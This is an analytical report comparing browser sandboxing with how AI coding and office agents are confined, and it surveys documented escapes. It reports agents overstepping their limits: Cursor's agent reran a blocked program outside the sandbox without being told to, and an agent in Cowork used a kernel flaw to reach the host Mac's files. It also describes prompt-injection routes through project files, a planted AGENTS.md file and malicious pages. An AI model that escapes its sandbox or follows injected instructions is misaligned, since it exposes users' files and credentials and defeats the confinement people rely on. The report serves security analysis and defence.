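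Better models helped change this, as did software that let them test their ideas. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. The Firefox team then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The system prompts a model to find a flaw in a particular file. The model writes and runs a test case, so it can discard suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. Mozilla ran many of these searches in parallel, each in a temporary virtual machine.

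The model looks for sandbox escapes by assuming that an attacker already controls the renderer. It can rewrite Firefox's code to do what the attacker wants, as long as the altered code runs only in the sandboxed process. It then looks for a way into the privileged process, Firefox's equivalent of Chrome's broker. Fuzzing is poor at finding such flaws. The models found several, and one also escaped RLBox through a gap in its checks on outgoing values.

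When Mozilla switched to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the system found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Throughout 2025, Firefox received about 20 to 30 security fixes a month. The monthly count rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and reached 423 in April. Outside researchers reported 41 of the flaws fixed in April.

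Firefox's bug count rose fifteenfold in the spring of 2026, but the browser hadn't become fifteen times less safe. One of the flaws was 20 years old and another was 15, so both were already there during the months of 2025 when counts were low. There had never been enough elite researchers to read all the code, though The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that such a researcher could have found every one of the bugs.

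Chrome's figures changed just as suddenly. Chrome 149 and 150 averaged 536 security fixes each, up from an average of fewer than 47 over the previous 23 versions. Google argues that an increase in fixes "is not a sign of failure", because each one removes an opportunity for an attacker. Google has an interest in saying so, with over a thousand bugs to explain, but it is right about old flaws. Fixing them makes the browser safer, provided that users install the fixes.

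Google has also started using AI to check new code before release, which stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May 2026. Those flaws won't appear in Google's published record, which covers flaws that reach the stable version of Chrome. AI therefore raises the count when it searches old code and lowers it when it checks new code. Chrome has also moved to a new version every two weeks, so counts per version are harder to compare with earlier ones because each version now covers half as much time.

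The same surge is visible outside browsers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws in all kinds of software from January 2025 to August 2026. Its monthly count of disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations and found around 2,500 in July, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

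Attacks also increased, but less steeply. Attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month in the first eight months of 2026, up from 10.5 a month the year before, Mascellino reported. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, with 22 in August alone. Google's researchers think most of the growth came from the exploitation of flaws that already had a patch, possibly with help from AI tools. If so, faster discovery carries some risk, because every new fix opens another patch gap.

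Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reported that attackers had exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. This ratio falls when defenders find more flaws, even if attackers exploit as many as before, so it can hide a rise in exploitation. The number of exploited flaws that Google's researchers considered high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

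AI has changed the mix of published flaws as well as their number. Half of the flaws that Google's researchers attributed to AI allowed an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. The researchers think this is largely because people often use the AI tools to examine critical infrastructure. They can't separate the two groups cleanly, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries. Cloud companies also often fix AI-discovered flaws without publishing them. CyberScoop reported on an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which found that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than others in the first half of 2026.

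The difference between the published flaw counts for 2025 and 2026 therefore reflects changes in the search more than changes in the software. Later counts may be just as hard to interpret. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, believes that the browser's defects are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. If he is right, Mozilla's monthly count should fall again, perhaps to its 2025 level, but because few flaws are left rather than because few have been found, as in 2025. Mozilla would have to keep searching just as hard to know which explanation was correct.

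### Why there is no failure rate

None of these measures gives the chance that a sandbox will fail in an hour of use, which someone deciding whether to trust it might want to know. To calculate that, a browser maker would need to know how many escapes succeeded and how many hours people spent browsing. It can estimate the hours, but it can't reliably count the escapes, because victims of spyware often don't know that anything happened.

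Even a correct average would mislead most users, because risk varies by person and over time. Attackers who have paid for an exploit chain choose their targets carefully, since each use might lead to its discovery. A diplomat may therefore face a much higher risk than a person looking up recipes in the same browser. The risk can also change overnight if an attacker learns of a flaw. The flaw that let a hijacked Chrome renderer read local files existed for more than 13 years, but it could hurt users only if an attacker knew about it.

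A failure rate per attempt would be easier to measure. Prompt injection tests already produce such rates, and Mozilla's AI searches produced some of the data needed to calculate one for browsers. Outside researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour, so Mozilla locked the prototypes in the privileged process by default. Its engineers later found many attempts to escape this way in the logs of the AI searches, and the change had blocked them all. Mozilla didn't publish the number of attempts. A full count of attempts and successes would give a failure rate, but only for one model attacking one version of Firefox.

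## How are agents on personal computers confined today?

The agent loop is the software that carries out a model's tool calls. For the agent that tidies the downloads folder, the loop runs on the user's computer and often starts other programs, such as a script that renames files or a converter that opens a PDF.

Confining an agent means deciding which of these programs to sandbox. Chrome sandboxes the renderer and trusts the broker, which mostly avoids interpreting untrusted content. The agent loop acts as a broker because it carries out requests, often with the user's own rights. But those requests come from a model that may have just read a stranger's file. Chrome's broker keeps a record of which site each renderer belongs to, but the agent loop has no similar record of whether a request to send an email came from the user's instructions or from text in the file.

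Some makers leave the loop outside and confine only the programs it starts. Others have tried putting the whole agent inside.

### A sandbox around each command

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works in a project folder on the user's computer. When first released, it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon tired of the requests, so Anthropic added a sandbox where the agent can run commands without asking.

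Claude Code's sandbox uses some of the same parts as Chrome's. On macOS it relies on Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox, and on Linux it relies on bubblewrap, an open-source tool based on namespaces. A sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folders the user adds. It can't connect to the network directly. Instead, a proxy outside the sandbox connects for it after checking the host name against a list of allowed hosts, which starts empty. When a command needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, but in "auto mode" a second AI model reviews the request instead.

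The proxy does roughly what Chrome's broker does when it fetches a page, but the default permissions are almost the reverse. In 2008, a Chrome renderer could reach any web address but almost no files, while a sandboxed Claude Code command can read almost any file on the computer but can't connect to a host until someone approves it. Programming tools use libraries and settings from all over the disk, so blocking reads would break many of them.

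The network rule is very important because a command can send anything it has read to an approved host. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has no built-in list of password files to block, so users have to either name the files they want to protect or block access to their personal folders. They can also mask a credential, which lets a command log in to a service without holding the password. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value when the request goes to an approved host.

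The sandbox also blocks commands from changing certain files inside the project folder, including Claude Code's settings files. Otherwise, a command could give itself more access for next time.

These limits apply only to shell commands, the kind a programmer types into a terminal. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading tax returns, the built-in reading tool may still open them. Local tool servers are programs that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They run with the user's full rights, as Flash did in Chrome in 2008. When Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop and asks for permission for each app.

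Claude Code also lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox, an option with no equivalent in a browser's renderer. Depending on the mode, the user or a reviewing model must approve the retry, or it runs without any check. A saved rule that approves a command also approves running it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that an injected prompt or a tired user could lead the outer process to run something unsandboxed. A strict mode disables these retries.

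Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so many people may never have used it. Chrome's users, by contrast, never had to turn on the renderer's sandbox. If a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox but a necessary component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. The sandbox doesn't cover commands that run directly on Windows, so Windows users who want it need to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

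### Codex and the missing Windows sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs every command in a sandbox by default. Commands can read files almost anywhere and write in the project folder, but have no internet access unless the user allows it. OpenAI could use the same kinds of mechanisms as Anthropic on macOS and Linux, but Windows was harder. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

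Wiesen first looked at what Windows already offered. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits an app whose developer knows in advance what the app will need. Codex runs whatever tools the model chooses, including programming languages and package installers, so nobody could list its needs in advance. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, can run almost any program, but it doesn't contain the user's project and tools. The Firefox that VMware ran in a virtual machine had the same drawback. Windows Sandbox also isn't available on the Home edition of Windows.

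Windows can also label a program as less trusted and stop it from writing to ordinary files. To use this, OpenAI would have had to label the user's project folder as less trusted too. Every other less trusted program could then have written to it.

For his first prototype, Wiesen used a restricted token, the mechanism that Chromium uses on Windows. Chromium's version fails almost every access check. Wiesen's version adds a second check only when a program tries to write. The write succeeds only if both the user and a special identity that Codex creates for its sandbox have permission to change the file. Codex gives that identity access to the project folder, so a command can write there but not in the rest of the user's files.

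The prototype had no comparable way to block network access. It changed settings that many programs read before connecting, so that their connections failed. But a program could ignore those settings, and some legitimate programs do. Wiesen called this protection "advisory" and decided it wasn't good enough.

The Windows firewall could block connections properly, but it couldn't identify a process by its restricted token. A rule against Python would have blocked every Python program on the computer, including the user's own. Wiesen therefore had Codex create two extra Windows accounts and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Codex runs each command under one account or the other, depending on whether the command may use the network. This provides the kind of boundary that Alpert saw in separate accounts, without requiring users to change how they work.

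Windows normally stops one user from reading another's personal folder, so running Codex under the new accounts would have kept it from reading files it was supposed to read. The installer therefore has to restore some of that access. It also needs an administrator's permission to create the accounts and firewall rules. OpenAI recommends this design in its documentation but keeps a simpler one, based on the user's own account, as a fallback.

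### A virtual machine for people who don't read code

Because Cowork is meant for office workers, its first version ran the whole agent, including the agent loop, in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could access only two folders on the host, one chosen by the user and one holding Claude's own data. The user's login credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. For each session, the virtual machine received a more limited token that could be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

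Choosing a folder in Cowork grants access to it, just as choosing a file in Chrome's upload window does. Cowork's users usually grant much more, though. A website receives only a copy of an uploaded photograph, while a Cowork folder may contain the only copies of hundreds of documents. Cowork therefore offers three modes for a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The no-delete mode would help prevent accidents like the one that removed Baude's syllabus, but not bad edits.

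Cowork ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine, which confined the entire local part of the agent, much as a browser confines a web page. Claude Code's outer process could let a command out of the sandbox, but nothing in Cowork could. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained complete control inside the virtual machine.

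Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop from the virtual machine to the host because the virtual machine sometimes failed to start. When that happened, Cowork stopped working and the user couldn't ask the agent what was wrong. Now Claude can still answer and help fix the problem. The code it writes still runs in the virtual machine.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. They were hard to audit in the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they relied on. Some had to run on the host anyway because they worked with programs there, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user might install, so administrators decide which ones to allow, or the user does on a home computer.

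Anthropic says that moving the agent loop had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. The argument is good for scripts that the model writes on the spot, since nobody can review them in advance. It doesn't cover local tool servers, because calls to them never enter the virtual machine, so the user depends on each server's own checks. Chrome's engineers, by contrast, have been trying to sandbox more of the browser, for example by experimenting with a sandbox for the Windows process that handles network traffic.

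Many home users will no longer encounter this design, because Cowork now runs Pro and Max subscribers' new tasks in the cloud.

### What the operating systems offer

Microsoft has begun building separation for agents into Windows. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace", a second Windows session that runs alongside the user's. The agent gets its own desktop and account. Chromium's renderers also have a separate desktop, but an agent can use its desktop to open apps, click and type.

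The workspace's first use was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature in which Microsoft's assistant operates apps for the user. Because the assistant works under its own account, Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft also commits to defending the workspace's boundaries under its usual policy for security fixes. Browser sandboxes have needed constant repairs, so a boundary is more valuable if its maker promises to maintain it.

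In December 2025 the workspace was still a preview and off by default. An administrator had to turn it on, which enabled it for everyone on the computer. An agent could then request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In newer preview versions, the user could choose to always allow access, never allow it, or be asked each time. Each agent had its own setting, but that setting covered all six folders together. Someone who wanted an agent to organize their Downloads folder might therefore also have to give it access to the tax returns in Documents.

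A newer system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), gives developers finer control. They list the files and network addresses a program needs, and MXC enforces the list with an appropriate form of isolation. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview in June, and Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reported the general release in October.

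*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the announcement of that release, gives the example of a coding agent updating a web site. The agent may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works, but it might also decide that changing them is the fastest way to finish. With MXC, the developer can let the agent read the settings but not change them, and the agent can't rewrite the policy. Chrome's broker works on the same principle, since a renderer can't edit the rules that limit it.

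MXC's process isolation restricts a program's access to files and the network while it runs in the user's environment. GitHub uses it for the code that its Copilot command-line agent generates. Session isolation is heavier and gives the agent its own account, keeping it away from the user's clipboard, keyboard and open windows. In June, Microsoft was also planning very small virtual machines for riskier work, citing research showing that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes.

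An agent that uses MXC can still have a lot of access, because the developer decides how much to confine, from a single piece of generated code to the entire agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a setup in which the agent stays in the user's session while its tool calls and code can run in containers. Claude Code's arrangement is similar, with the trusted agent loop also outside the sandbox.

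On Macs, agent makers have relied on Apple's general-purpose tools. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, and Cowork's virtual machine used Apple's Virtualization framework. During the preview, Microsoft also listed Seatbelt as MXC's default mechanism on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. These products share some of their most important protections, so a flaw in Seatbelt could affect agents from several companies at once.

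macOS also asks for the user's consent before one program controls another through Apple's automation system. Claude Code's sandbox goes further and blocks such control by default, because a command could otherwise open an app outside the sandbox and have it do the work.

### The agent as a web page

Kinlan's Co-do, the demonstration that Willison wrote about in January 2026, puts the agent loop in a web page. The loop therefore runs in a renderer, and Chrome's broker controls its access to the computer.

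According to Willison, Kinlan used the browser's File System Access API, which gives a web page access to a folder the user picks. He also used a content security policy, a list of rules that a developer supplies with a page, to limit which addresses the page may contact. He ran code with WebAssembly in web workers, which are background tasks that a page can start. He also worked out how to place one frame inside another so that the network rules apply to the inner one.

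Co-do relies on the browser's sandbox, which users already have and browser makers keep repairing. Willison found that Co-do felt similar to Cowork but didn't need a multi-gigabyte local container. Co-do is also the closest match to the browser model, because the entire local part of the agent runs inside the sandbox.

The folder feature worked only in Chrome, as far as Willison could tell. Firefox and Safari let a page read a folder's contents but not change them, so an agent could answer questions about files but not tidy them. Willison also complained that the sandbox for frames was poorly documented, especially how it behaves in different browsers.

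Even in Chrome, a web page can't simply start programs installed on the computer. An agent like Co-do could sort downloaded files, but it couldn't send a summary through the user's desktop mail program. The browser protects files outside the folder the user chose, but the agent can still damage files inside it, and their contents go to the AI provider.

### Agents with the user's full rights

Some agents have no sandbox between them and the user's files. Codex has none in its full-access mode, and neither does Claude Code on Windows outside WSL2, although Claude Code still asks for permission in its ordinary modes. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, can also read and change whatever its user can when it runs without a container or a separate account. The closest browser counterpart is the single-process Firefox or Safari of early 2008.

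In June 2026, Microsoft announced another option for OpenClaw users on Windows. They can run its main components using MXC, and a companion app helps with setup. NVIDIA has also built a package on MXC for always-on agents, which the makers of Hermes Agent planned to include in their Windows app. An OpenClaw user's protection therefore depends heavily on how they install it.

The table compares the designs in the forms described above. For Claude Code, it assumes that the user has turned the sandbox on.

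| Design | What it confines | What stays outside | Who can grant exceptions | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands and programs they start | Agent loop, built-in file and web tools, local tool servers | The user or, in auto mode, a reviewing model | None for commands until someone approves a host |
| Codex on Windows | Commands and programs they start | The main Codex program | The user | None for commands |
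| Cowork's local virtual machine, later version | Code that the agent runs | Agent loop, local tool servers, saved credentials | The user picks folders and connectors; company administrators can restrict folders | Approved addresses only |
| Windows agent workspace, 2025 preview | Apps that the agent uses | The user's own desktop and session | An administrator enables it; the user controls access to six folders | Microsoft's guide describes no limit |
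| MXC | Whatever the developer puts in a container | The rest of the agent | The developer or an administrator | Depends on the policy |
| Co-do | The agent loop and its tools | The model, at the AI provider | The user picks the folder; the developer sets the network rules | Addresses the page's rules allow |
| OpenClaw without a container | Nothing | The whole agent | Nobody needs to | Same as the user's |

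### What confinement costs

People who use a confined agent often notice the sandbox, unlike people visiting an ordinary website. Claude Code's sandbox breaks several common programming tools. Docker, which packages software into containers, doesn't work inside it. Many database programs can't connect even to an approved host, because they can't use the proxy. On a Mac, some tools can't open a browser window for the user to log in.

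Anthropic's documentation suggests a fix for each problem, often to run the tool outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full rights. Anthropic advises keeping these exceptions narrow, because a broad one can let Claude write code and run it outside the sandbox. The image editor's exceptions pose the same problem, but a programmer may need a new exception for every tool.

The sandbox can also fail to start. Recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular form of Linux, block a feature that bubblewrap needs unless the user changes a system policy. A Claude Code session on Linux that ends abruptly can leave behind empty, read-only files that later prevent the user from saving permission choices. An experienced programmer can easily fix these faults, but someone who only wanted their downloads sorted might turn the sandbox off.

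Installing Codex's Windows sandbox requires an administrator and changes the access lists on real folders, which can take a long time when a project contains many files. OpenAI runs part of this work in the background so that users don't have to wait. Wiesen notes that changing the sandbox's rules on Windows can require another slow pass over the access lists, while on a Mac, Codex can just generate new rules for Seatbelt.

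Windows' agent workspace had odd side effects because Windows treated the agent as another user. In one preview version, the computer wouldn't go to sleep while a Copilot conversation was active. A user who tried to shut it down might see a warning that somebody else was still using the PC and could lose unsaved work.

Virtual machines create a different problem for companies, many of which install software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. When security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't see what the agent was doing. The virtual machine isolated Claude from the host, so the security software on the host could see only a single process and not what happened inside it.

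Anthropic currently lets administrators collect Cowork's activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as monitoring activity live. An attacker who sends data out through a permitted route may finish before anyone reads the log.

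## How have agents' sandboxes failed, and can the failures be counted?

Since mid-2025, security researchers have reported dozens of ways around the limits that makers place on their agents. Nearly all the reports describe demonstrations on the researchers' own computers. Only a few involve code escaping a sandbox the way an attacker escapes a browser's renderer, and in the rest a different boundary failed.

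### Settings that took effect too early

Programmers often download projects written by strangers. A project's folder can include settings for any agent that works on it, and some of those settings make the agent's software run a program. Claude Code therefore asks the user whether to trust a new folder.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a stranger's project act before the user had answered a prompt. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at start-up and ran the program they named. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar flaw in Codex, which ran commands from a project's settings at start-up without asking the user.

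A sandbox around the model's commands makes little difference here, because the agent's own software starts the program before the model has done anything. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads the settings. Its engineers now advise other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet, which is how browsers have treated web pages from the start.

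### Files that other programs trusted

In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings about four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* describes the common pattern. The agent writes a file in the project folder, which it is allowed to do. A program outside the sandbox then acts on the file with the user's permissions.

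Programming tools automatically read the project folder all the time. An editor checks it for the right version of Python, and Git, which tracks changes to code, checks it for settings. An attacker would only need to hide an instruction where the agent would read it, such as in the project's documentation.

Not every finding fits the pattern exactly. Some agents' lists of forbidden actions left out something the operating system allowed. Other agents checked a command's name against a list of "safe" commands but didn't check its options. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI could contact Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with high privilege.

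Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products. According to Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI*, Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower severity because an attacker would have to deceive a developer or get one to trust a malicious project. Pillar objected that developers take that risk every day.

These attacks are sandbox escapes, because the sandbox was meant to stop the agent from running commands on the host. Pillar doesn't call them classic sandbox escapes, because the agent stays within its limits.

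### Browsers with extra powers

Several coding tools now contain a browser so the agent can see the website it is building. On 29 October 2026, the firm Forever Security published flaws in five of these browsers. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) lists three rules that an ordinary browser enforces: a web page can't run commands on the computer, a page stored on the disk can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write in the address bar. The makers had relaxed restrictions to make their browsers more useful to the agent, and each product failed to enforce one of the rules.

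In Codex, Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code editor, a page stored on disk could read files far outside its project. In GitHub Copilot, a page could display a false address. In Cursor, a page could pass instructions to the agent and, if the user pressed Enter, get it to run the attacker's program.

Cursor's sandbox blocked that program. The agent then ran it again without the sandbox, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that whether the attack works depends on which model the agent uses.

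### Two disputes over Cowork

Two other firms published attacks on Cowork's local virtual machine in July 2026, and Anthropic disagreed with both about how much they mattered.

Armadin reported its attack in March. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that the attack gave the attacker full control inside the virtual machine on Windows and removed the limits on network access. Anthropic replied that this didn't qualify as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

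That answer is reasonable for a home computer. Someone who can run programs as the user can already read the user's tax returns without using Cowork. The attack also starts on the host and ends in the virtual machine, which is the reverse of most escapes. Companies have more reason to worry, because their security software can't monitor what an attacker does inside the virtual machine.

Accomplish AI's attack started inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files all over the Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. It used a flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of the virtual machine, which let it reach the Mac's files through a shared connection that ordinary users of the virtual machine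 couldn't open.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no direct fix. The next version of Cowork ran tasks in the cloud by default. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, called this a partial mitigation because people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed.

### The programs outside the sandbox

Unlike most of the other attacks, Accomplish AI's resembles a browser exploit chain, with one flaw to gain control and another weakness to get out. A browser escape usually needs something to malfunction, but in much of Pillar's research the sandbox allowed a write and a program outside it read a file, both as intended.

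A browser's broker can also trust a renderer too much, but the broker is one program, and its engineers know that any message from a renderer may come from an attacker. On a programmer's computer, any program that reads the project folder can end up doing the broker's job, and its developers may never have considered that.

This makes the problem harder to fix. Google can fix Chrome's broker itself, but an agent's maker can't fix Git, Docker and every editor add-on. It can only stop the agent from writing certain files or contacting certain services, as Claude Code does with its own settings files. To do this completely, the maker would need to know every file that any program might act on, and the user can install a new program at any time.

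### Marking files from strangers

Windows has long had a partial solution to a similar problem, which is that a downloaded file looks like any other file once it is on the disk. Browsers attach a label called the Mark of the Web to the file. Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft manager who has worked on its browsers, explains on his blog, text/plain (2016), that the browser saves a small hidden record with the file. The record includes a number for the zone the file came from, with 3 standing for the internet.

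Other programs can then take more precautions with the file. If the user double-clicks a marked program, Windows checks its reputation, runs any antivirus scanner and may ask for confirmation. Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a sandbox and, since 2022, has blocked macros, the small programs that documents can contain. macOS has a similar label for downloads, called quarantine.

The programs in Pillar's research had no such warning. text/plain's *Downloads and the Mark-of-the-Web* notes that Windows often treats files from the internet more cautiously than files generated locally. A file written by an agent is generated locally, even if a stranger's instructions determined its contents.

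Agents could mark their files too. Browsers faced a version of this problem when web sites gained direct access to folders on the user's disk, the feature Co-do relies on. According to text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022), browsers then had to start marking files that sites wrote this way. Lawrence advises that any program that creates files from untrusted data must mark them, including an agent that has just read a stranger's CV.

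An agent's maker could easily add the mark to files that the agent writes with its built-in tools. Marking files that come from commands is harder, because a command can start any program, and that program may not support the mark. The operating system would probably have to help. Windows' agent workspace might make this easier, since Windows can already distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

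Lawrence calls the mark "valuable, but fragile", and it has often failed even for ordinary downloads. For a few years, Firefox didn't add it if the user chose to open a file instead of saving it. Some programs lose the mark when they unpack an archive. It also disappears when a user copies the file to a FAT32 disk, the format that defeated Chrome's sandbox in 2008.

The Mark of the Web, which Windows uses to identify downloaded files, would be more fragile with agents. Windows doesn't check the mark on programs started from a command line, which is how coding agents usually start them. Some command-line download tools never add the mark, so files that an agent downloads with them look like local files.

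Marking a file also raises the question of what other programs should do with it. Office's sandbox suits a downloaded invoice because the user only wants to read it, but a programmer who asks an agent for code wants to run it. If every file from the agent carried the mark, the programmer would have to keep removing marks to get any work done. The mark could be limited to files written after the agent had read something from a stranger, but in many tasks that would soon include every new file.

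It may be more useful for agents to read the marks that browsers put on downloaded files than to write such marks themselves. Coding agents treat certain files as instructions if they find them in the folder where they start. *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that an agent on a company's computer tried to install a known malicious package because it followed instructions in a file in the downloads folder. Nobody knows how the file got there, but Forever Security, which stopped the installation, says that a web page can save such a file without a click. A browser on Windows would normally have marked a file saved this way. An agent could refuse to take instructions from marked files and still read them as data.

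Anthropic already marks much of what Claude produces, but the marks indicate only that Claude may have written or processed something, not whether it is safe. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported models embed a watermark in their text, including in Claude Code and Cowork, and attach signed credentials to some types of file. A harmful file that Claude wrote for an attacker would carry the same watermark as a harmless one. Git couldn't check for the watermark anyway, because Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to the detector.

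### Standard parts and custom parts

Anthropic's engineers draw a different lesson from their failures, writing that the standard isolation tools in their products held, while the parts they had built around those tools had flaws. The standard tools include hypervisors, which run virtual machines, and filters on requests to the kernel. The main custom part to fail was a proxy that let data out through an approved address. The engineers attribute the difference to skilled attackers, who were testing the standard tools long before AI agents existed.

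Other research mostly supports them. In *Bad Vibes*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported that every type of flaw they found was present in numerous coding agents. The agents' makers had written their own code to decide which commands were safe and which files were off limits, and many had made the same mistakes. On a Mac, Seatbelt enforces whatever rules the agent's maker supplies, so a gap in the rules leaves a gap in the sandbox even when Seatbelt works perfectly. Armadin went through an Anthropic Windows service that passed on two settings without checking them, so it didn't have to break Microsoft's hypervisor.

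Accomplish AI's attack is harder to reconcile with the lesson. Anthropic's engineers had written their post before the attack became public, since Willison (2026) linked to it on 30 May. The attack exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel, which is about as standard as software gets. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* notes that the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June, so it was no longer a zero-day when Accomplish AI disclosed the attack in late July. But the virtual machine has its own kernel, which most users don't know they have and can't update by updating macOS. The patch gap that worries Chrome's engineers therefore exists here too.

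The kernel flaw by itself gave the agent control of just the virtual machine, and the hypervisor didn't fail. The agent reached the Mac because Cowork had shared far more of the Mac's files with the virtual machine than those in the folder the user chose, and relied on the virtual machine's kernel to keep the agent away from the rest.

Two of Cowork's isolation mechanisms were supposed to keep working after a takeover of that kernel, but the limit on access to the Mac's files evidently wasn't one of them in the version that Accomplish AI tested. A standard component failed first, and the way Anthropic used it allowed that failure to lead to an escape. Chrome's designers avoid this problem by assuming that the renderer is already compromised and putting the important checks elsewhere. Agent makers could reasonably assume the same about the kernel inside a virtual machine.

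Anthropic's comparison may also make the standard parts look better than they are. A flaw in a custom proxy is attributed to the product that uses it, while a flaw in the kernel is attributed to Linux. Researchers who want quick results also have good reason to start with new code. The standard parts are probably still the better choice, but the public reports don't show how much better.

### What the tallies contain

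Ashkenazi and Tsukerman made 26 reports about flaws in how agents check commands, which led to 7 CVE numbers. Another 43 reports concerned file access and led to 9. They classed 13 more as sandbox escapes, which led to 1. When they stopped counting, their totals were more than 81 reports and 18 CVE numbers, some of them not yet public.

The figure of 13 escapes is probably too low. In several agents, the sandbox covers only the tool that runs commands, and commands on the approved list usually run outside it. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman point out that most of the other flaws they found therefore also let an attacker get around the sandbox. Counting those flaws as escapes would raise their total from 13 to several dozen.

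CVE numbers are no more consistent. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman received about one for every four or five reports. OODA Loop's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an ‘IDEsaster’* describes another investigation, which found just over 30 flaws and led to at least 24 CVE numbers. The two studies covered many of the same products, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so the difference probably has more to do with how CVE numbers are assigned than with the software. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most of the big makers fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers. They warn that an agent with few CVE numbers probably has more than a few flaws.

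Pillar's total of seven findings also depends on how flaws are counted. Pillar counted the Docker flaw once, although it affected three products. Counting it once per product would bring the total to nine.

Forever Security published the flaws in all five embedded browsers on the same day, but the makers had handled each flaw differently.

| Product | Date of Forever's report | Maker's response, as of late October 2026 |
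|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27 July | No reply to the researchers and no fix; OpenAI told the press it was working on one |
| VS Code | 10 September | Microsoft declined the report |
| Claude Desktop | 23 July | Anthropic declined it, then accepted another firm's report of the same problem, filed a day later |
| Cursor | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October without a security notice |
| GitHub Copilot | None before the fix | GitHub had fixed it independently on 13 October |

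Counting accepted reports would leave out VS Code, and counting public security notices would leave out Cursor. The flaw in Claude Desktop could count as zero based on Forever's report, one based on the flaw itself, or two based on the number of firms that found it.

Microsoft and Anthropic both declined Forever's reports because the user had agreed to trust the project folder. On that view, a malicious page in a trusted folder hasn't crossed a boundary, because the user removed it. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Zorz that everyone agrees to that trust because the tools are unusable without it. No outside body decides between Forever, which sells monitoring for agents and benefits from alarming reports, and the tools' makers, which benefit from a narrow definition of a flaw.

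Browser makers have arguments like this too, but they have settled more of them. Under Chromium's written threat model, the browser has failed if a hijacked renderer reaches the user's files, even if the user chose to visit the page.

### Users and real attacks

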